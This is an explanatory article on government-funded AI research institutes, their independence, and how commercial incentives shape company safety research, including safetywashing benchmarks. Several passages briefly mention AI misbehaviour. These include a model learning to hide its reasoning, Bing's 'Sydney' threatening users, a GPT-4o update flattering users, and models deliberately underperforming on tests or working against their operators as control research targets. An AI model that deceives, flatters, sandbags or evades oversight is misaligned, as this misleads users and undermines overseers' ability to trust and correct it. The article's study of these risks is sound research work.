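# Public AI research institutes: mandate, independence and research priorities

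## What public AI research institutes are

A public AI research institute is a body that one or more governments have charged with researching artificial intelligence and that runs mainly on public money. Most study what advanced AI models can do, how they go wrong and how far people can control them. The oldest is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. By July 2026, nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of such bodies, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*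 (2026).

### Why governments want research of their own

Commercial labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. They also run most of the tests on those systems, keep most of the results, and earn money once a model is on the market. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak objected that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, while they were competing to build the best models fastest. He argued that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework".

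The UK government set out a fuller case a week later in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It argued that companies did safety research, but to no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify their results. Some tests, such as those bearing on national security, require secret information that only governments hold. Ministers also needed to understand the technology before they could write sensible rules for it. A public body might also pass warnings between companies, since competition law and trade secrets limit what they can tell one another.

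A university or a private auditor could also check the companies' work, provided it had access and no stake in the result. The argument from secret knowledge is narrower, but it does explain why a state body is needed.

A serious argument for doing safety research inside companies is that researchers there can see how a lab builds and runs its systems. Chatham House, a London think tank, raises the possibility that the best safety research happens there, next to the cutting-edge work. Outsiders learn of a problem late, if the company tells them at all, and good researchers may not want to work away from the most advanced systems.

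Company leaders have issued warnings about AI for years, but a public research institute can give a government an assessment of the evidence from people who do not sell the technology. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, but the assessment he cited came from a UK AISI letter. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

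### Basic terms

A model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. In an email spam filter, for example, the weights determine how strongly words like "prize" or "invoice" count towards treating a message as junk. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and study its internal workings. A company can keep them private, give some users limited access, or let anyone download them, which makes the model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall weights after their release.

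An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The UK government stated explicitly that its evaluations have no pass mark. They resemble a medical check-up, in which the doctor measures, reports and perhaps warns, and the patient decides what to do. Evaluators can underestimate a model, for instance if they never find the instructions that bring out its full ability, so a poor score on a test of hacking skill is weak evidence that the model cannot hack.

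This is part of the appeal of interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. An evaluation is like a mechanic driving a car round the block and listening for odd noises, whereas interpretability is like opening the bonnet and finding the worn belt.

Reliability is how rarely a system fails at its task, including under unusual conditions. A reliable smoke alarm goes off at nearly every fire and stays quiet over burnt toast, even when the battery is low. A high average score can hide failures under unusual conditions, because a model may answer almost every ordinary question correctly but fail badly on a rare one that nobody thought to test.

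Trustworthy AI here means AI whose behaviour is reliable and can be checked by people other than its maker. Drivers accept the reading on a petrol pump, even though the garage owns the pump and profits from every litre, because an inspector can test it with a measuring can. If no inspector could test it, an accurate pump would still be reliable, but drivers would have only the garage's word for that.

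### Four kinds of body

Government testing institutes are the most common kind. UK AISI tests leading models before and after their release, advises ministers, and researches ways of making models safer. It reported having more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026. An institute's mandate is the written statement of its purpose, together with any legal instrument that gives it force. UK AISI's mandate is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. CAISI, in the US, runs similar tests but has a more mixed mandate. NIST lists CAISI's tasks as including evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical dangers and assessments of rival countries' systems. But CAISI is also industry's main point of contact in the US government, and is charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

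Germany's institute is the newest. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish it (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). It began as a "virtual" institution, with a small core that draws on staff and expertise at two existing authorities, one for information security and one for telecoms and energy networks. Its long-term scope is unsettled. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, while the digital ministry has announced a broader second phase.

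Public funders of research programmes choose a problem and pay outside teams to work on it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), for example, funds work on mathematical guarantees of how AI systems behave. Funders and testing institutes overlap, since UK AISI, a testing institute, also has more than £15 million to give out in grants.

Networks that pool resources have no large laboratory of their own. The EU's Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute in its pilot phase, is meant to bring together computing power, data and researchers now spread across separate places. The international network of testing institutes is looser, and its members compare methods and agree on good practice.

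The large public laboratory exists only as a proposal, known as "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Its advocates disagree about what it should do. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants it to build Europe's own models as well as study them. Chatham House discusses an international version that might do only safety research. A laboratory that trains no frontier models would be less independent, because it would have to ask companies for access to theirs.

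The table covers testing institutes, plus the EU's AI Office for contrast. For France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, it lists the host when each institute was founded.

| Body | Country | Host | Main function | Regulates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | Tests models, researches risks and remedies | No |
| CAISSI | United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements, helps develop standards | No |
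| AI Safety and Security Institute | Germany | Virtual, within two federal authorities | Assesses advanced models for the government | No |
| National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | France | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat | Coordinates evaluation work across state bodies | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canada | Federal industry department | Runs and funds safety research | No |
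| Japan AI Safety Institute | Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Writes guidance on evaluation | No |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Evaluates and researches AI risks | No |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Develops methods for testing AI systems | No |
| AI Office | European Union | European Commission | Enforces rules on general-purpose models | Yes |

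The "no" entries in the last column reflect a choice to separate testing from regulation. In American car safety, by contrast, the same federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the standards. The usual argument for separating these jobs in AI is that companies will cooperate more freely with a tester that cannot punish them, and Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups pressed this view on the German government. The drawback is that a testing institute cannot block a model's release. In Britain, the developer decides whether to release a model, whatever UK AISI finds.

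### From a British taskforce to an international network

The first institute grew out of a body with a different purpose. In April 2023 the British government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government's announcement, presented the taskforce as a way to build the country's own capability in the technology faster. The investor Ian Hogarth became its chair and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, an arrangement modelled on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

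By the autumn, the British government's taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was working mainly on safety. Government papers show that when it became the AI Safety Institute, it kept only the safety research and evaluations, while the work on building up British AI stayed in the science ministry. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a Center for AI Safety paper, says the body's purpose stayed the same under all its names, which the government's papers do not fully support.

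Sunak launched the British institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, had announced an American institute within NIST the day before. Japan and Canada followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to support such institutes and build links between them. The statement described their work as safety research, testing, developing guidance, or some combination of these. Pralle and colleagues note that this remit is narrower than the one Germany has since outlined for its own institute. The international network began in November 2024. Germany's 2026 decision fulfils a promise made in Seoul, although the British and American institutes and the network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

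### Two senses of independence

Supporters of these institutes often call them independent without saying of whom. Commercial independence is freedom from influence by companies with a stake in the findings, and political independence is freedom from influence by ministers or officials over findings, staff and publication. An institute can have one without the other. A research group that depends on a company's grants may face little political pressure, while a ministry's own research unit may be free of commercial influence but still have to be careful about what it publishes before an election.

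Public institutes can face political pressure, and the case of CAISSI suggests that this can bring commercial pressure with it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said that CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that the White House would politicise decisions on matters like bioweapons and mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. If it muted findings for that reason, companies would be influencing the centre through politicians, and rules against company money or company staff would not prevent it. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence and perhaps funding.

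Five things largely decide how much independence of either sort an institute has: access to models, money, staff, legal form and freedom to publish.

Companies have the most leverage over public institutes when they control access to the models being tested. UK AISI's research depends on this access, which companies first pledged to provide. Chatham House doubts how much such pledges mean without regulation, and an institute that relies on one has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is testing. Open-weight models are the exception, so CAISSI could assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without asking the company for access.

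Publicly funded institutes don't need corporate sponsors, but politicians decide how much money they get. In 2023, the British government promised to fund its institute for the rest of the decade, provided the institute kept showing that it needed the money. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

Staff bring ties to industry and government. In mid-2026, UK AISI's chief technology officer was a former team lead at OpenAI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Excluding people with such ties would rule out many of those who know how frontier models work.

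Legal form determines how easily a government can move, reshape or close an institute. UK AISI has no statute of its own, and in July 2026 Burnham moved it from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office as part of a general reorganisation (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In the United States, a House committee has advanced a bill that would put CAISSI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

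Publication is the hardest of the five to judge from outside, because readers cannot see what an institute has withheld. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the British institute would publish selected results and withhold material that was commercially confidential or sensitive for national security. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, though NIST still releases the centre's draft guidance for public comment. UK AISI's letter of November 2026 was published at Burnham's request on the same afternoon that he cited it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

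## How commercial incentives shape safety research in AI companies

Commercial incentives shape a company's safety research mostly through ordinary management decisions. Managers decide how many researchers to hire, which experiments get computing power, when results are due, which papers may be published, and whether a worrying result should delay a launch. The profit motive can influence these decisions, and so affect what the company learns, without anyone falsifying results.

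Suppose a researcher at a commercial lab wants to know whether long conversations with its chatbot make some users dependent on it. She needs to hire two colleagues from a budget that also covers sales staff, and to test the newest model on chips that could be serving customers. The study would take a year, and her manager would prefer work that improves the next release. If she finds dependence, the company's lawyers will worry that the paper could be used in a lawsuit. If the remedy is a less engaging chatbot, acting on the finding will reduce the company's revenue. A manager could defend each of these decisions, but together they will probably prevent the study.

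### Staff, computing power and deadlines

Few people at the leading companies seem to work on safety full-time. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on her column, she counted roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The figure is rough because it comes without a definition of a safety role and combines two or three people at xAI with about 200 at OpenAI.

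OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, as Tetley (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%.

Job advertisements give a rough idea of where AI companies are growing. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) looked at open roles in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research, a much wider category than safety research, made up 12% and 7%. These percentages are a poor guide to budgets because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. They also leave out computing power, which may matter more than headcount, since a safety team can't run large experiments without it.

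Commercial pressure for quick returns favours some kinds of safety research over others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three commercial reasons for doing such research: it may improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its product more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) serves all three purposes. People rate a model's answers, and training then makes the kinds of answer they liked more common, so the model becomes more helpful and less offensive.

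Debate is a technique for checking the work of future models, when people may no longer be able to do so unaided. Two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments, and a human judge decides between them. Debate is too undeveloped to improve current products, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF, whose benefits are more likely and come sooner.

### What the companies publish

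Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to a single topic after reading its title and abstract. Work on human feedback made up 39% of the papers, interpretability 24%, robustness (coping with strange or hostile inputs) 13% and safety evaluations 11%. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may have more to do with its history and values than with any general incentive.

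At the other end, they found one paper on "model organisms", which are simple demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour that researchers build to try out safety techniques. They found none on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another or on controlling a model that may be working against its developer.

Delaney and colleagues predicted slow progress on three topics unless governments, charities or universities stepped in: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and "safety by design", which includes mathematical proofs of how a system will behave. The prediction about model organisms has held up poorly, since Anthropic has published several. Delaney and colleagues left control off the list, and OpenAI now names "safety oversight & control" among its safety teams and projects in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit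 that campaigns on the dangers of AI, uses the index to grade AI companies twice a year.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample to examine how much research studies AI in everyday use as well as in the laboratory. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

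They also searched the titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and hallucinations. Only 4% of company papers matched, compared with 6% of university papers. Six company papers covered behavioural matters such as flattery and persuasion. No paper from either group covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots.

The gap between 4% and 6% comes almost entirely from two topics. Universities published 53 papers each on medicine and misinformation, while companies published nine and eight. Without those topics, each group's share is a little over 3% of its papers. Relative to their output, companies published about twice as much as universities on hallucinations and coding errors. This fits the theory about incentives better than the overall gap does, because paying customers notice a wrong answer, while the harm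 from misinformation often falls on someone else.

Strauss and colleagues think that commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risk both drew researchers towards the model itself and away from the people using it. The second explanation complicates the case against commercial incentives, because worrying about human extinction seems unlikely to help sell software.

Universities neglect addiction too, although they have no chatbot business to protect. One likely reason is that the companies hold the conversation logs researchers would need. A newer count in *Brainrot* (2026) covers papers at leading AI conferences, regardless of who employs the researchers. Safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, or from roughly 9% to 12% of all papers. The biggest safety topic was "information hazards", and *Brainrot* argues that researchers overlook addiction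 and the loss of human skills.

### Safetywashing

Paper counts don't measure whether the research made anyone safer. To show that, companies often cite benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that yield a score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A company that trains a bigger model will then get a higher "safety" score, and can advertise the improvement without having done any safety work. They call this safetywashing, and it can happen without any intent to mislead.

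They tested the idea on 26 chat models. They took the models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and rescaled them so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of the twelve tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, so one number per model could summarize most of the differences in the twelve results. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and *w* lists the weights, the models' capabilities scores are *B* × *w*.

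Next they compared the models' order on capability with their order on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%.

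For comparison, mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
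| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of American social stereotypes | 28.5% |
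| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint from harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A model can do well on ETHICS by recognising right and wrong, even if it doesn't act accordingly. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how models tend to behave, and more capable models did worse on both, though only slightly on MACHIAVELLI. The choice of benchmark can therefore determine whether a new model looks safer or more dangerous than the last one. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting the results of a test that largely measures capability as evidence of safety. The test consisted of unambiguous questions included in a bias benchmark only for comparison.

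A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, patients benefit whatever caused the improvement. But the company can't use the score to show that its safety team achieved anything beyond what capability work would have achieved alone. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since randomly assigned scores would also have one. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's, so the percentages may have changed.

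### What stays unpublished

Companies have some good reasons not to publish safety research. A paper on how a model resists attack could help attackers, and a technique that makes a model safer may also help a rival make its own model more capable. Delaney and colleagues also cite national security and the effort of writing a paper. They suspect that robustness research in particular is more common than published papers suggest. When a company publishes nothing on a subject, outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applied, or whether the result was embarrassing.

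Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research fell overall between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite press reports that Google DeepMind may be withholding research for competitive reasons, and note that it has changed from a pure research lab into one that develops a product, Gemini.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI also found that developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks for frontier models, and that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. In June 2026, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity, was encouraging academics to publish more openly because the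 companies were sharing less.

OpenAI describes its own record more favourably. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had sped up the sharing of unfinished safety research, partly through a blog it launched in December 2025. In May 2026 it used the blog to report that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of damage. The report shows that OpenAI does not publish only flattering results, but outsiders still depend on its judgement of how serious the mistake was.

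### When a finding would delay a product

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic has since dropped that promise and now commits to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

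Google DeepMind's first safety framework said the company "would put on hold" further work in some circumstances. The second said the company's response "may involve" doing so, and later versions contain no such commitment. Meta's framework used to say "Stop" for its highest level of risk and now says "Develop with Mitigations".

Max Tegmark, who chairs the nonprofit behind the index, said the companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). His organisation both criticises and grades the companies, and it gives them credit for answering its survey, but the changes in wording are in the companies' own documents.

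Anthropic's defence is that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a company that holds back alone could make matters worse. That could be true, but acting on it means that a safety finding at Anthropic is now less likely to delay a model when a competitor is close behind, which is when the commercial pressure is greatest.

Outsiders may not hear about it when a company's tests put a model above its own threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of such a result. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments in comparable cases, where it thinks that would help safety.

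Some employees have left and gone public with their worries. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in a two-page resignation letter that "the world is in peril". Another wrote an opinion piece for the New York Times. Tech Brew described ethical concern as common to the departures, though the exact reasons varied.

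Resignations are weak evidence about how a company treats its research. People usually leave a job for several reasons, colleagues who are content don't publish letters saying so, and a warning about the state of the world is not an accusation against an employer. A resignation letter would be more informative if it named a study that managers had stopped or a result they had ignored.

### The case for safety research inside companies

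Company researchers can examine the newest models during training, compare versions that customers never see, and test fixes on the systems that need them. An outside team may work on an older or smaller model and find that its results don't carry over to the newest ones.

Companies also produce a lot of the work that other researchers rely on. In the sample collected by Strauss and colleagues, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI, against 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect fame, since papers about widely used models attract attention, but these counts still suggest that the companies take an interest in safety. Delaney and colleagues point out that all three were founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks from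 AI. Their staff's convictions may lead to more safety research than profit alone would justify.

AI companies also fund some safety research by outsiders. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund that UK AISI had set up for independent research. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a main focus. OpenAI counts independent testing and basic safety research as part of AI resilience.

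The main commercial incentive for safety research is that unreliable products are bad for business. Microsoft suffered when the chatbot it launched with its Bing search engine took on a second personality, "Sydney", and threatened users. Hospitals and carmakers won't buy a system that fails unpredictably, so a company can win such customers by making its models more robust. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o worldwide after finding that it flattered users too much, a step that a public testing institute could only have asked it to take.

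Companies have a commercial incentive to fix failures that customers notice and dislike. The incentive is weaker when customers enjoy the fault, as some may enjoy flattery, or when the fault harms someone else, such as the target of a scam message that a model helped to write. It is weakest for rigorous evaluations, because a company benefits from a test that its model can pass. Delaney and colleagues point out that paying an outside firm to design the test only partly solves this, since companies may prefer to hire firms with easier tests. They conclude that governments and philanthropists should support work on evaluations regardless of how much companies do themselves.

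### Research that incentives favour and neglect

In the table, "data" means a count of published papers. A count can show that a topic is rare, but the reason is always open to argument. Including unpublished work could change the results, especially for robustness.

| Research | Position | Likely commercial reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Favoured | Makes products more helpful | Data: 39% of 80 company papers |
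| Interpretability | Favoured | Helps improve models and recruit staff | Data: 24% of the same papers |
| Robustness | Favoured | Opens markets where failure is costly | Data: 13%; argument that more stays unpublished |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | Favoured | Customers notice them | Data: about twice the universities' share |
| Harms in medicine and from misinformation | Neglected | Findings could invite lawsuits | Data: 17 company papers against 106 from universities |
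| Addiction and attachment to chatbots | Neglected, by universities too | A remedy might reduce use | Data: no papers in the sample of Strauss and colleagues |
| Interactions between AI systems | Neglected | Little immediate benefit to the developer | Data: none of the 80 papers, up to July 2024 |
| Safety by design, including proofs | Neglected | Slow and uncertain pay-off | Data: two of the 80 papers |
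| Debate and other long-term methods of supervision | Neglected | No use in current products | Argument |
| Evaluations that a company's own model might fail | Neglected | A failure harms reputation and may delay a launch | Argument |

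## How a public institute chooses its research

A mandate rarely specifies which experiments an institute should run. UK AISI's mandate, for example, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which could justify studying chatbot addiction as easily as testing models' hacking skills. Someone has to turn the mandate into a list of research problems, find people to work on them and decide how long to fund them. These choices largely determine whether public money funds research that companies neglect or work they would have done anyway.

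### From mission to programme in the CERN for AI plan

*Building CERN for AI* (2025) sets out the most detailed rules for choosing research, for an institute that does not exist yet. The plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that wants Europe to build its own models as well as study them. The institute's mission would be to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI (systems that handle many kinds of task, as chatbots do) and to speed up uses of AI that enrich society.

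CFG then suggests three principles for selecting programmes. A programme should serve the mission. It should be a big bet, with potential benefits large enough to make up for many failures; CFG gives the example of an institute that is still worthwhile when only 10% of its programmes meet their goals. It should also have additionality, meaning it tackles a problem that universities, companies and others are unlikely to take on without the institute.

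The programmes fall into four areas. Foundational programmes study general-purpose AI itself, including interpretability, model designs with mathematical limits on their outputs, and systems that reason more reliably. Scaling programmes turn promising methods into large models or datasets, such as a collection of anonymised European health records. Applied programmes build things people can use, such as software to run a continental power grid entirely on renewable energy. Hardware programmes cover efficient chips and tamper-resistant features that could help verify how people use the chips.

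CFG would reserve at least 25% of spending on computing power and staff for foundational programmes, because it expects funding to shift towards projects with quick results otherwise. This is an equal share for one of four areas. The minimum would protect research on interpretability and reliability from neglect, but the institute could still spend the other three-quarters on batteries, laboratory robots and chips.

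Some of CFG's examples fit its principles poorly. One foundational programme would reduce hallucinations, a problem companies already have a commercial reason to fix. An applied programme would develop AI for cybersecurity, which many customers will pay for. CFG also wants the institute to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one" and to work closely with companies, and both aims favour projects that produce results early. CFG does not say which principle should take priority when they conflict.

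Much of the remaining procedure comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, and from Britain's ARIA, which follows the same model. A programme would begin with an open call for proposals or with a field the institute had already chosen. The successful applicant would become a programme director on probation and spend three months refining the plan and defending it before the institute's leaders and independent experts. By the end, the director would need a strategy, an estimate of resources, measures of success and review dates.

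Directors who passed could award grants, set challenges and choose partners with little interference for five to seven years. The leadership would decide how secret the work had to be, and whether to spread it among partner institutions or give it to an in-house team.

A three-month trial puts most of the scrutiny before most of the spending. That suits slow research, since a seven-year project may have few results to show at an annual review. But it also makes funding depend heavily on one early judgement, and a director who argues well may beat one with a better idea. CFG concedes that it is too soon to judge ARIA, founded in 2023, by its results. CFG cites ARIA's Safeguarded AI as an example of a suitable foundational programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in that programme working on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check how a system behaves.

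CFG also worries that countries with a say over individual programmes might favour those that help their own industries. It would therefore let governments set the strategy and leave the choice of programmes to the institute's leaders. This could also reduce commercial pressure, because a company seeking a subsidy might persuade a friendly minister more easily than a panel of scientists.

### What UK AISI puts first

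UK AISI chooses its research by first identifying dangers to the public. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) lists the factors it weighs: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the risk much worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to deliver the remedy.

Whether an institute is the best body for a job is a separate question from additionality, which is whether the work would be done without it. Government scientists with access to classified information may be the best people to test whether a model helps with weapons, even if companies run similar tests. Work on a dull machine learning problem may be additional because nobody else is studying it, even though any good university could.

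The agenda covers six areas of risk: cyberattacks, science that can be used for harm, crime, AI systems acting without meaningful human oversight, influence over people, and society's ability to cope with widespread AI. Two more groups study how to measure what models can do. Three others study remedies: safeguards against misuse, ways to contain an AI system that works against its operators (control), and ways to build systems that do not try to do so (alignment).

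The cyber team's work shows how a broad area becomes a research project. Researchers and security officials describe a plausible attack, list the skills a model would need to help with it, and build tests for them. By 2025 they had more than 80 automated tests.

UK AISI often begins its search for remedies by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. One sketch concerned an AI agent used inside a company, where it might leak sensitive data. The argument depended on three claims: that testers had brought out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards would work as well in use as in the test, and that the developer had been cautious in using test results to predict what would happen in use. Any claim that lacks good evidence becomes a research problem. This gives UK AISI a reason to fund quite abstract work, provided somebody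 can say which gap in a safety case it would fill.

UK AISI's 2025 agenda had no separate interpretability team. It treated interpretability as a tool, for instance for catching a model that deliberately does badly on a test, and wanted researchers to compare it with methods that need only the model's answers. UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists interpretability as one of three problems for alignment research, with the narrow aim of ensuring that a model's remaining errors do not form a pattern that defeats its users' intentions. Everyday reliability gets less attention. Unreliable outputs that endanger health or security are one item in a list of risks to society.

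UK AISI is open about the government's influence on its agenda. It notes under each of ten research areas that the list of topics may grow, "informed by government priorities". It also withholds some of its methods and objectives as too sensitive, and gives no details of its work on dangerous science. This prevents outsiders from checking whether the undisclosed research follows the published criteria, although secrecy about weapons is easy to defend.

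The emphasis on security has continued. UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed eight vacancies in October 2026, with teams for cyber and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, human influence, alignment, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

UK AISI leaves more room for slow research in its grants to outsiders. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with other public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic. OpenAI joined later. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the project's two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

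Both questions are about security, but UK AISI sorted the research areas by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists cryptography, complexity theory, cognitive science and benchmark design among them. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also mentions interpretability, and quotes Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough". Slow progress is a reason to spend more on the whole field, but it does not help a panel decide which projects would go ahead without its money.

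UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) describes how the institute chose 60 projects to fund from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. About one in 13 applications succeeded overall, compared with about three in five of those shortlisted, so most rejections came at the first stage.

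The first round awarded over £27 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000. One went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could restrain AI systems, and another to Stanford researchers trying to make the results of training more predictable. A company facing a release date would have little reason to make either project a priority.

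Even so, additionality is not among the five criteria, and feasibility and actionability both count against a big bet. UK AISI does look for additionality in another scheme, the Challenge Fund, and its *Grants* says applicants should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". These grants go up to £200,000, and a decision should take eight to ten weeks.

### Priorities set by groups of experts

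An institute can also take its priorities from the field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines existing agendas, including those of UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore in April 2025, and the organisers revised it to keep the points of broad agreement.

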